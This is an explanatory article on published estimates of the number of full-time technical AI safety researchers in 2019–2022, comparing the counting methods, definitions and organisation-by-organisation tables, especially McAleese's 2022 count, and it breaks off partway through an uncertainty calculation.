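# Estimates of the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers, 2019 to 2022

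## What was being counted, and why

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. A few institutes, university groups and companies took it up in the 2000s and 2010s. Towards the end of the 2010s, people who gave career advice or wrote about the field began publishing guesses at the number of researchers. Their figures for 2019 to 2022 range from about 50 to about 300 full-time technical researchers. The field grew in those years, but some of the spread comes from differences in what people were counting.

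### Narrow and broad senses

Most of the headcounts use "AI safety" in the narrow sense of work meant to reduce existential or catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In a 2022 article on the subject for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton described an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. McAleese (2022) also used the narrow sense in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and noted that it usually excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems.

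In the broad sense, AI safety includes any research on making AI systems reliable, secure, fair or explainable, whatever its motive. Stopping an image classifier from failing on blurry photographs qualifies, for example, but whether that work is also AI safety in the narrow sense depends largely on the team's reasons for doing it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, draw nearly the same line. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which includes work on privacy and misinformation. Under their Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems. They find the catastrophic view in the self-description of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical research on aligning AI with human aims. They find the wider view in a definition that mentions only unintended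 behaviour in machine learning systems. They also note that many researchers would probably agree with the wider definition if asked, but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. So a survey that asked people "do you work on AI safety?" could give a quite different total from the one a knowledgeable insider would get by sorting the same people by hand.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed research on AI safety in the broad sense. It searched two large databases of research papers in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest of the eight categories, "undesirable behavior", includes a paper on corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off), a classic concern of the narrow field. These proportions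 are not a fair measure of the two fields' relative size, because the review left out the Alignment Forum and similar sites, where a lot of narrow-sense work appeared. But they suggest that a count in the broad sense would consist mostly of people whom the narrow counts were not meant to include.

### Technical work and governance work

Technical AI safety research is machine learning, mathematical or conceptual work on making AI systems safe. Examples in 80,000 Hours' more recent profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, include working out what goes on inside a neural network, testing models for dangerous abilities, and having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge which is telling the truth. Governance work deals with the rules and institutions around AI, and the profile's examples include auditing standards, liability law and control over access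 to computing power. Strategy research is about which risks matter and what to do about them, and is usually grouped with governance. McAleese also classed "meta-level" work, including his own headcount, as non-technical.

In August 2022, Hilton estimated that there were about 300 people in all, of whom he thought around two-thirds, or about 200, did technical work. McAleese's estimate the following month was also about 300, but it counted only technical researchers. The two figures are easy to confuse when quoted without saying who was counted, even though they differ by about 100 technical researchers.

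### Heads and full-time equivalents

A headcount is the number of individual people, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. Statisticians who measure research staffing keep the two apart, following the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for research statistics. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one of the United Nations' development indicators, repeats the manual's formula for FTE, which divides the hours that a person or group actually spends on research over a period, usually a year, by the hours in a conventional working year. If three people give AI safety 100%, 50% and 20% of their time, the headcount is 3 and the FTE total is 1.7.

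- Headcount: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- FTE: 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7

Counting only full-time researchers gives a third answer, 1. Forum posts on the subject switch between these ways of counting. McAleese wrote that he would count only full-time researchers, then added that because he wanted to measure research capacity, he was really counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working 20 hours a week count as one. The choice makes no difference at an organisation where everyone works full-time on safety, but it matters a good deal for a professor who also teaches, or an engineer who works half on safety and half on product.

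The term "researcher" also needs defining. Eurostat (2026) follows the official usage, in which researchers are professionals who create new knowledge or manage projects to that end. The broader category of "R&D personnel" adds technicians and the administrators who directly serve the research. McAleese used "researcher" for research scientists, research engineers and research analysts. Hilton left out people still training for the field and was unsure whether to count a safety organisation's operations staff, though he thought such ambiguities were much smaller than the errors in his data.

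### Why a small number mattered

80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. It ranks the world's problems partly by neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that one more person can do into three factors, which multiply together:

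- scale: the good done for each per cent of the problem solved
- solvability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent added to resources
- neglectedness: the per cent that one extra person adds to resources

The headcount is used to judge how neglected the field is. Neglectedness matters, the reasoning goes, because people take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less to do. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. On that assumption, one more researcher does six times as much good in a field of 50, where they add 2% to the workforce, as in a field of 300, where they add a third of 1%.

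Career advisers used the low headcount as a reason to join the field. In a summary, Hilton claimed that solutions to AI risk were very neglected, cited a figure of about 300 people worldwide, and concluded that an AI-related catastrophe might be the world's most pressing problem.

It is less clear how much the exact figure mattered. The framework gives a problem 10 points if it has 10 full-time staff, 8 if it has 100 and 6 if it has 1,000, so each tenfold increase lowers the score by two points. Interpolating between these values gives about 8.6 for 50 people and 7.0 for 300. The lowest and highest well-known figures therefore differ by about a point and a half, and 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or fewer between two problems as something of a close call. When staff and money give different scores, the framework uses the lower one. Hilton put spending on reducing the worst AI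 risks at around $50 million in 2020, which scores about 6.6, already lower than the score for 300 people. Spending would therefore have determined the score unless the headcount passed 500.

Choosing between the narrow and the broad sense could change the neglectedness score far more. If the broad field had 10,000 people, it would score 4, three points below a narrow field of 300. Changing only the headcount would not be legitimate, since the scale and solvability of the problem would change along with its definition, and 80,000 Hours tells its readers to keep one definition throughout.

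*Against neglectedness*, a forum essay about the same framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours grants that neglect is a good sign only when others have passed over the problem for bad reasons. A problem can also be neglected because there is nothing useful to do about it.

This gave the people publishing the estimates a reason to care what the numbers were. 80,000 Hours was recommending the field while estimating its size, and many of the other estimates came from people who wanted more researchers to join. The framework includes a warning that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. That is a reason to check definitions, but it isn't evidence that anyone distorted a figure. Hilton published a 90% interval of about 100 to about 1,500 people, which would be an odd choice for someone trying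 to promote a small number, and McAleese's technical total was higher than the earlier ones he had collected. A low figure could also be embarrassing, and one of the first commenters on Hilton's post asked how a problem could have been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade and still have only 300 people working on it.

80,000 Hours now thinks that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, but it still calls the problem neglected. It points out that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

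### Who employed the researchers

Some technical safety researchers worked at companies building advanced AI, such as DeepMind. Others belonged to university groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or to nonprofits like Redwood Research. Some worked independently, often on grants. McAleese gives the example of John Wentworth, one of the most prolific authors on the Alignment Forum. A university group might list its members on a web page, while an independent researcher might be identifiable only from forum posts.

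No government office counted AI safety researchers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes the number of research staff by sector and field of research, both as headcounts and as full-time equivalents (FTEs), but AI safety is not one of its categories. In the United States, the nearest official occupation is O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which covers theorists, designers and inventors across all of computer science. AI safety research did not require a licence, so there was no professional register to consult.

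The closest thing to an official count from the period relied on coarse official categories. In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) went through the federal list of occupations and picked out 54 whose members worked on AI products or could do so with a little training. Those occupations employed 14 million people in 2018, about 9% of American workers. Gehlhaus and Mutis counted every member of each occupation because they wanted to include the whole pool of possible talent. Their most technical group alone had nearly 4.8 million people. If 300 safety researchers had all lived in the United States and belonged to that group, they would have been about one in 16,000 of its members.

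Their research centre, CSET at Georgetown University, has since moved to a narrower category, "AI development jobs", which it identifies from the text of job advertisements. CSET's reason is that official occupations lag behind technology and group different roles together, which applies even more to AI safety. Even the new category covers any job that contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems, so it could include both researchers making models more capable and researchers making them safer, without distinguishing between them.

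That left volunteers and advisers to do the counting, and they had to find the researchers' names themselves. One source was AI Watch, a public database of people, organisations and positions in AI safety. Issa Rice started it in October 2017, and Hilton used it for his estimate.

### The period, and the ways of counting

The 2019 to 2022 estimates describe the AI safety field before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after which AI became a common topic of everyday conversation. In 2020 OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a short written prompt. The safety organisations Anthropic and Redwood Research opened in 2021, followed by Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Nine of the eighteen entries in McAleese's table of founding dates are from those two years. The field has grown a great deal since, and in *AI Safety Field Growth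 Analysis 2025* (2025) McAleese estimates that it has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

The simplest way to get a figure was a hand count. Someone who knew the field thought through the groups in it, guessed how many people each had, and gave a round number. This is quick, and it may be roughly right when the field is small and the person is well connected, but nobody else can check the number without knowing which groups the person counted.

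In an organisation-by-organisation count, the author lists each organisation, estimates how many researchers it has and adds up the estimates. Readers can then dispute one estimate without rejecting the whole count. However, people with two affiliations can be counted twice, and people outside the listed organisations may be missed.

A top-down estimate multiplies a large population by the share thought relevant. If there are 20,000 AI academics and 1% of them do relevant work, the estimate is 200, and it doubles to 400 if the share is 2%. This method counts academics whom no insider would have thought to list, but the result depends almost entirely on one small percentage that is very hard to observe.

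Finally, an author can combine estimates made in different ways, as 80,000 Hours eventually did with three. This helps most when the estimates err for different reasons, so estimates that all draw on the same list of names benefit least.

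## Hand counts and rough figures, 2017 to mid-2022

Most of the figures published before September 2022 are round numbers with little calculation behind them. Some of the later figures draw on earlier ones, so there are fewer independent estimates than published figures.

### From 2017 to 2019

In 2017, Robert Wiblin wrote in the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, an early and much-quoted figure. He seems to have included strategy researchers as well as technical ones, because the profile described both kinds of research as ways of working on the problem. If so, the number of technical researchers was even lower. He also wrote that around half the staff of a research organisation do other jobs, such as accounting and project management, but it is unclear whether his figure includes such staff.

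Wiblin did not break the figure down by organisation. It was probably an informed guess, since he had talked to well-placed people for the profile, including a DeepMind researcher and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was one of the first groups to worry about advanced AI. The headcount has the same footnote as an estimate that the world would spend $9 million on AI safety in 2017, which suggests that the two had a common source. They are at least compatible, since $9 million divided among 100 people is $90,000 each.

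Safety teams were small in 2017. OpenAI's third safety researcher was about to start work, according to the introduction to that year's 80,000 Hours interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

Spending is a poor substitute for a headcount, though. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an article from the same year, describes how several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. These moves significantly increased spending on safety, with perhaps a smaller effect on output, but did not change the number of researchers.

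In March 2019, people answering a question on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared, counted 37 safety-focused researchers as of September 2018, not counting those at MIRI. Another 38 people worked on safety part-time. Unlike Wiblin's figure, this count separates full-time from part-time work. If the part-timers spent half their time on safety on average, they added 19 full-time equivalents (FTEs), increasing the total by about half. The answers also put the Berkeley branch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at 8 to 11 researchers.

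The lowest well-known figure, about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety, comes from the news site Vox. McAleese dates it to 2020, but Trevor Levin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022) cited "around 50" for 2018. Both figures may come from the same article. In November 2020 the EA Handbook, an introduction to effective altruism, linked to Vox's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, whose web address contains the date 21 December 2018.

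If that is where the 50 came from, it probably describes 2018, and it fits the LessWrong answers well, since 37 people plus a dozen or so at MIRI makes about 50. In that case, it would not be evidence that the field was still that small in 2020. McAleese reports no method for the Vox figure.

### Leech's lists of names

In 2020 Gavin Leech, a PhD student, looked for the names of individual researchers. Low figures like Wiblin's had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. By the time he wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech 2020), he had decided that these figures were too low, mainly because they left out academics working on related problems. One example he gave was Seb Farquhar's spending total of $9.09 million, which excluded anyone working "for other reasons" on transparency, auditing or verification.

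Most of Leech's post is a model of that academic work. But he also needed the size of the field that the older figures had been describing, which he called "EA safety": the safety teams at places like MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, together with independent researchers. He offered four overlapping lists:

- 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and to his knowledge 37 of them were full-time.
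- About 110 researchers appeared in a review of 2019's AI safety research by a forum writer called Larks. Leech thought most were effective altruists or close to the movement.
- 400 people belonged to an 80,000 Hours Google Group on AI safety, almost all of them junior.
- 778 people had entries in AI Watch, the public database, which had last had a big update in 2018.

The largest of these numbers is 21 times the smallest, although Leech was describing one field at one time. He warned that the AI Watch total was a raw count that included many inactive people and many who worked on existential risk in general. The Google Group measures interest in the field more than work in it. The other two lists, which include only people who had written something, agree quite well, at around 100 names.

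Neither of those two is a count of full-time researchers. Only 39% of the Alignment Forum authors were full-time as far as Leech knew, and he noted that the field had a lot of hobbyists. Larks's review would omit full-time researchers who published nothing that year or whose employer kept their work private, as MIRI did with some of its research at the time. Leech's 37, a subset of forum authors in 2020, is easy to confuse with the 37 in the LessWrong answers, a tally for 2018 that left out MIRI.

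### The *State of AI Report* and its seven organisations

The best-known figure for 2021 came from outside effective altruism. In *State of AI Report*, an annual slide deck on AI research, business and politics, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) wrote that fewer than 100 researchers were working on AI alignment at seven leading organisations. They presented the small number as a worry, and asked whether too few people were trying to make sure that transformative AI went well. Both had a financial interest in AI, since Nathan Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, and Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 100 start-ups. It is hard to see how that interest would bias a count of alignment researchers.

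They counted only long-term alignment research, meaning work on giving increasingly powerful AI systems goals aligned with humanity, and explicitly left out safety research on nearer-term problems. The seven organisations included university labs and companies. DeepMind had the largest team, led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic had the highest share of its staff on alignment, at 42%, followed by "HCAI", presumably CHAI, at 36%.

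Those percentages suggest that Hogarth and Benaich classified people one by one rather than relying on each organisation's description of itself. Anthropic called itself an "AI safety and research company", but they counted fewer than half of its staff. They described their method only as "primary research" by their own team, which could mean reading staff pages, asking the labs or something else.

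The executive summary of the same report gives a lower number. Hogarth and Benaich wrote there that fewer than 50 researchers were working full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs. This doesn't contradict the other figure. "Major AI labs" probably meant only the companies among the seven, which would leave out the university groups. Counting only full-time researchers may also have lowered the number. But the summary refers to "AI safety" without limiting it to long-term alignment, so someone who read only that page would take the number for a count of a much wider field.

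McAleese cites a 2021 presentation, almost certainly Hogarth and Benaich's, as estimating that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on technical alignment, but does not mention that the count covered only seven organisations. This omission makes a partial count look like a world total. Hogarth and Benaich also named several smaller groups that had recently taken up alignment, including Redwood Research (ten people), the Alignment Research Center and David Krueger's new group at Cambridge. The seven organisations probably did not include these groups or the independent researchers, so the world total could easily have been above 100.

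Benaich and Hogarth now describe the number on the report's website as a narrow staffing estimate that could not cover the whole safety field. But the launch post for the following year's report, State of AI (2022), presented it alongside an estimate of 300 safety researchers at large labs.

### The 450 effective altruists

A much larger number for 2021 covers members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. McAleese reports that the movement had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members that year, of whom 450 were working on AI safety. Levin took a similar figure, 430 people working on AI, from the EA survey of the movement's members, and he pointed out that it included people in governance.

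The figure covers effective altruists who say they work on AI safety, whether or not they do technical research. Someone who manages an office at a safety organisation or recruits students into the field could reasonably give that answer. The figure also leaves out any researcher who isn't an effective altruist.

People also tend to overstate their own expertise. At EAGxBoston, an effective altruism conference, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. Levin checked the first five of them in alphabetical order and found four undergraduates and one PhD student. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to treat self-reported figures as staff numbers. Levin also scaled the conference up to a movement of 10,000 people and got about 700 with an interest in technical safety research, though the proportion he gave would produce about 920.

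### The forum figures of 2022

In a 2022 Twitter thread that McAleese summarises, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, responded to the claim that AI safety had become saturated. He estimated that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 researchers in total, up from about 30 in 2017.

Multiplying two rough numbers compounds their errors. Eight groups of eight would be 64 people and twelve groups of twelve would be 144, and it would be hard to say from memory which was closer. Todd's 30 for 2017 is compatible with Wiblin's "fewer than 100" for the same year, especially if Wiblin was including strategy researchers, but it shows how loose Wiblin's upper limit may have been.

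Levin's own estimate, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 June 2022, was that 100 to 200 people were doing technical safety research full-time. He called it an order-of-magnitude estimate and listed what had gone into it:

- the figure of fewer than 100 for 2017
- the figure of around 50 for 2018
- the 430 people from the EA survey
- a claim that an introductory course on AI safety run from Cambridge had close to 100 facilitators for its technical track, most of whom did not do such research for a living

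Two of the four were older guesses, and the other two counted people who worked mostly or partly on something else. Levin gave no formula for getting from these to his range of 100 to 200. Opinion in the field also influenced the range, since many readers of his first draft told him that its figure, "under 1,000", was far too high. His range's agreement with earlier figures therefore only weakly confirms them.

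Leech replied within minutes that 100 to 200 was a serious undercount. His own "extremely incomplete" count from two years before had come to 300, and the field had grown since. Levin went through that count and found several entries that looked too high:

| Organisation | Leech's count | What Levin found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford) | 34 | 4 in the AI safety research group |
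| MIRI | 40 | 9 on the research staff page |
| CHAI | 41 | 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants |
| CSET | 5.8 | no technical alignment researchers that he knew of |

Leech had reasons for the high numbers. At the Oxford institute he had counted research scholars because he expected their programme to grow, which it didn't. At CHAI he had included PhD students. For MIRI he had relied on well-connected people who told him that its staff page was far from complete. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought MIRI's true number was between 9 and 40. This uncertainty affects the older figures too. Adding 9 people at MIRI raises the 2018 tally from 37 to 46, and adding 40 raises it to 77.

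Levin's four corrections would take about 84 people off Leech's total and leave about 216. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Leech had included strategy and policy people, and had estimated that they made up half the field, so the comparable technical figure was 150. Some of the people Levin removed did policy work, so applying both corrections in full would subtract them twice. But either one alone brings the 300 most or all of the way down to Levin's range. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought Leech's numbers had been much too high in 2020 and still were.

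Even the non-technical half of Leech's count looks doubtful. A commenter with several years in AI policy guessed that only about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality policy work, and was very sceptical of any list with more than 75. That guess left out the more academic strategy research, which Leech had included, so it doesn't settle whether Leech's count was too high.

The objection that the field had grown since 2020 is stronger. When others in the thread pressed him for a current number, Leech guessed 600 people, counting anyone working seriously on at least one alignment project, and 350 FTEs. He called the second number a "dumb guess" and did not want anyone to treat it as authoritative. Together, the figures imply that the average person spent a little under 60% of their time on this work. Much of his disagreement with Levin was therefore about whom to count, though 350 FTEs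 is still well above 200. Stefan Schubert, who had asked for the estimate, said he would love to see a systematic study.

McAleese also cites a 2022 LessWrong post that put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 150, the middle of Levin's range. McAleese reports no method for this estimate.

By mid-2022, most people who offered a number for full-time technical researchers said 100 to 200, and Leech was the main dissenter. None of these headcounts came from a grantmaker, although grantmakers would have known the names of many people they paid. Each year in the table is the year the figure describes.

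| Year | Source | Figure | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wiblin | Fewer than 100 | People working on AI safety, apparently including strategy | No breakdown |
| 2017 | Todd, reported by McAleese | About 30 | AI safety researchers | None reported |
| 2018 | LessWrong answers, March 2019 | 37 plus MIRI's staff; 38 more part-time | Safety-focused researchers | Hand count |
| 2018 or 2020 | Vox, reported by McAleese | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers | None reported |
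| 2020 | Leech | 94, of whom 37 full-time | Alignment Forum authors since late 2018 | List of names |
| 2020 | Leech | About 110 | Researchers in Larks's review of 2019 | List of names |
| 2020 | Leech | 400 | Members of an 80,000 Hours Google Group | Membership total |
| 2020 | Leech | 778 | Everyone in AI Watch | Raw database count |
| 2021 | Hogarth and Benaich | Fewer than 100 | Long-term alignment researchers at seven organisations | Own research, not described |
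| 2021 | Hogarth and Benaich | Fewer than 50 | Full-time safety researchers at "major AI labs" | As above |
| 2021 | Community figure, reported by McAleese | 450 | Highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety | None reported |
| 2022 | Todd, reported by McAleese | About 100 | AI safety researchers | Ten groups of ten |
| 2022 | Levin | 100 to 200 | Full-time technical researchers | Judgement from older figures and community data |
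| 2022 | Leech, replying to Levin | 350 | FTEs | Guess |
| 2022 | LessWrong post, reported by McAleese | About 150 | Full-time technical researchers | None reported |

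## Counting organisation by organisation: the September 2022 estimate

On 28 September 2022, three months after Levin's post, McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the most detailed count of the period. Its totals now stand at 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Most earlier estimates gave little more than a number, but McAleese also published his figures for each organisation, and readers began disputing them within a day.

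### Filling in the rows

McAleese meant to count only work on existential risk, in full-time equivalents (FTEs). At a small nonprofit devoted to safety, that is close to the number of researchers on the staff. At DeepMind, which had more than 1,000 employees, he had to decide which few dozen people qualified. He used four kinds of source, given here in his own order of reliability:

1. web pages that list an organisation's researchers
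2. answers from people who worked there
3. publications, which he collected with scripts
4. LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees

He counted how many different people had written Alignment Forum posts, DeepMind papers tagged as safety research, and OpenAI papers that he classified as safety research himself. An author count is a rough substitute for a staff list. It includes engineers who helped with one safety paper and then went back to other work, and it misses anyone who has not published recently. LinkedIn totals are rougher still because they include people who do no research.

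Each row has a best estimate, a 95% interval and a rating, which reflects how much information McAleese had and how confident he was.

| Technical organisation or group | Estimate | 95% interval | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
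| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10 | 5–20 | High |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 | High |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford) | 10 | 5–30 | Medium |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | High |
| Sam Bowman's group (New York University) | 8 | 2–10 | Medium |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group (Berkeley) | 8 | 2–10 | Medium |
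| David Krueger's group (Cambridge) | 7 | 5–10 | High |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group (MIT) | 5 | 3–7 | High |
| Apart Research | 4 | 3–6 | High |
| Aligned AI | 4 | 2–5 | High |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (Carnegie Mellon) | 3 | 2–8 | Medium |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (Prague) | 2 | 2–8 | Medium |
| Alignment Research Center | 2 | 2–5 | High |
| Encultured AI | 2 | 1–5 | High |
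| **Total** | **277** | **99–558** | **Medium** |

McAleese had high confidence in 12 of the 22 rows, but those 12 contain only 86 people, or 31% of the total. The top five rows contain 160 people, and his confidence in each of those rows was medium or lower.

He also seems to have favoured round numbers. He gave six organisations exactly 10 researchers each, and 11 of his 22 lower bounds are exactly 5. The last digit of 277 therefore means very little, and 300 is a fairer figure, even though rounding adds 23 people. McAleese thought the true figure could be higher because he had probably missed some organisations. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that, to be conservative, the right order of magnitude was about 100. People can therefore cite the same post for 100, 277, 300 or, with non-technical researchers included, 400.

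The non-technical table has 13 rows and a range of 41 to 203. The largest rows, with 10 people each, are CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy staff of OpenAI and of DeepMind, and a row for everyone else. For that last row, McAleese looked at about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and found about eight people who did not work at the other organisations. He trusted the non-technical total less than the technical one because non-technical work is harder to define and he had spent less time on the estimate.

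### The row called "Other"

The largest row is "Other", which makes up 29% of the technical total. Without it the total would be 197, just inside Levin's range of 100 to 200. McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months and kept those who did not work for any organisation in the table. They include independent researchers such as Wentworth, master's and PhD students, and people in programmes such as SERI MATS, which paired newcomers with mentors, and Refine, Conjecture's incubator for new research ideas.

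Probably not all 80 worked full-time. McAleese did not explain how he applied his full-time rule to someone known mainly from forum posts. Two years earlier, Leech had known of only 37 full-time researchers among 94 forum authors. If the same share of McAleese's 80 were full-time, the row would have about 31 people and the total would be about 228. However, McAleese may already have removed the hobbyists when he looked people up, in which case this correction is too large.

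Trainees raise a related problem. Someone who spends three months in a summer programme counts as one researcher in a snapshot taken that summer, but as a quarter of an FTE over the year. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought that SERI MATS alone had 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. McAleese's interval for the row, 15 to 150, is wide enough to allow for all of this, and is wider than Levin's range for the whole field.

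### Corrections from readers

McAleese revised the table repeatedly in its first week. He had started with 30 people at CHAI, but a LessWrong reader thought that perhaps six people there did recognisable alignment research, including the centre's head, Stuart Russell. McAleese went back to CHAI's website and found 40 people: eight researchers and research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He was willing to count students and interns as researchers, but he settled on 25 because he doubted that all 40 worked there full-time and thought he had already counted some of them as forum authors.

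Staff pages were his most reliable kind of source, but this one could support a count of 6, 25 or 40. People disagreed about which of the staff listed to count, though nobody disputed the list itself.

MIRI's website showed one leader and nine research staff, so he cut its estimate from 15 to 10. The comments under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* include the original intervals for several of the revised rows, so those intervals can be compared with the revised figures. The last four rows below are from the non-technical table.

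| Row | First estimate | First 95% interval | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 30 | 10–60 | 25 |
| MIRI | 15 | 10–30 | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10–40 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 5–15 | 4 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 5–70 | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 5–10 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 5–20 | 4 |

Four of the seven final estimates are below the original 95% interval, and two more are right at its lower end. If the intervals were well judged, only about one in twenty estimates should fall outside them. Readers probably commented on the rows that looked most wrong, so the rest of the table may be more accurate. But the comments depended on who happened to read the post and which organisations they knew, so nobody may have checked the rows that drew no comments. An error of a third in any one row would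 not be surprising.

McAleese also raised OpenAI's non-technical count from 5 to 10 after a reader told him that 5 was too low, and added eight people at the research group Rethink Priorities after one of its staff wrote in. These additions offset most of the cuts, so the non-technical total fell only from 93 to 86. A commenter, Mauricio, had argued for about 55. He had heard that CSET had well under 10 safety-focused researchers, but McAleese kept his estimate for CSET at 10.

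Some rows disappeared. McAleese deleted Google Brain and Meta because he had very little information about them, which in effect counts their safety researchers as zero. (One reader said he would be very happy to learn that Meta had five.)

The biggest change was to "Other". Kwa pointed out that several of the forum's top authors worked at organisations that already had their own rows, so McAleese was counting them twice. On 2 October, after checking the authors one by one, McAleese announced a new figure of 80 for the row. An early reader had thanked him for a best estimate of "around 200", so the total was probably much lower before that week's changes. He added the Prague and Carnegie Mellon groups in February 2023, so the 277 is not strictly a September 2022 figure. The table behind his growth model still has the uncorrected figures of 30 people at CHAI and 15 at MIRI.

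### Other figures for the same teams

A month before McAleese's post, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) described about two dozen research efforts and gave a rough size for most of them. Its figures for seven of the larger organisations can be compared with McAleese's.

| Organisation | McAleese | Larsen and Lifland |
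|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 25 | About 20 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 20–25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | About 35 technical staff |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 12–15 |
| MIRI | 10 | 11 |
| Conjecture | 10 | About 20 |
| Total | 112 | About 152 |

Using their numbers for these seven would raise McAleese's technical total to about 317. Half of the difference comes from Anthropic, where Larsen and Lifland counted the whole technical staff of 35, with a question mark. The year before, Hogarth and Benaich had put the share of Anthropic's staff working on alignment at 42%, and 42% of 35 is 15, which is McAleese's figure. The match is partly luck, since the percentage is from a different year and covers all staff, but it suggests that 35 is too high for safety research alone. The difference for Conjecture is harder to explain, because McAleese had high confidence in his estimate and Larsen and Lifland's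 figure of 20 is at the very top of his interval, although some of the 20 may not have been researchers.

The figure of 30 for OpenAI also appears in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post from the same month by Jacob Hilton, who worked there. He estimated that the company had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. McAleese's estimates for alignment and policy were 20 and 10, each a third lower. As an employee, Hilton should have known the numbers better than an outsider, but OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed a draft of the post, and in March 2026 he added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements.

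The count for OpenAI also depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Jacob Hilton's figure of 30 apparently included both people who worked on making OpenAI's current products behave well and people who worked on "scalable alignment", meaning methods for systems too capable for people to supervise. A later commenter on McAleese's post guessed that the scalable alignment team had consisted of only 5 to 10 people. McAleese's estimate of 20 is between the two figures.

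Benjamin Todd also commented, saying that his Twitter estimate of 100, based on ten groups of ten, had been off the top of his head and had missed a year of growth. By then he was using an estimate of 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

McAleese himself has since given lower figures for some organisations. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* he counted 10 people at CHAI, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at GoodAI, though he raised Anthropic to 40. These figures are for 2025, so the lower ones could mean that the teams had shrunk or that he was counting more strictly.

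### How wide the range should be

McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up the lower bounds and then the upper bounds. That would be a 95% interval for the total only if the estimates in every row were too high together or too low together. For the total to be 99, DeepMind, Redwood, Conjecture and all the others would have to be at their lower bounds. If the errors were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and much of the error would cancel.

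The usual way to combine independent errors is the "root-sum-of-squares" method, which NIST, the American standards agency, describes on its guidance page *Combined Standard Uncertainty*. For McAleese's table, this means squaring the distance from each estimate to its bound, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. McAleese did not do this calculation, but it uses only the numbers he published.

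| Row | Distance down | Squared | Distance up | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 65 | 4,225 | 70 | 4,900 |
| CHAI | 20 | 400 | 25 | 625 |
| DeepMind | 15 | 225 | 40 | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 225 | 30 | 900 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 100 | 25 | 625 |
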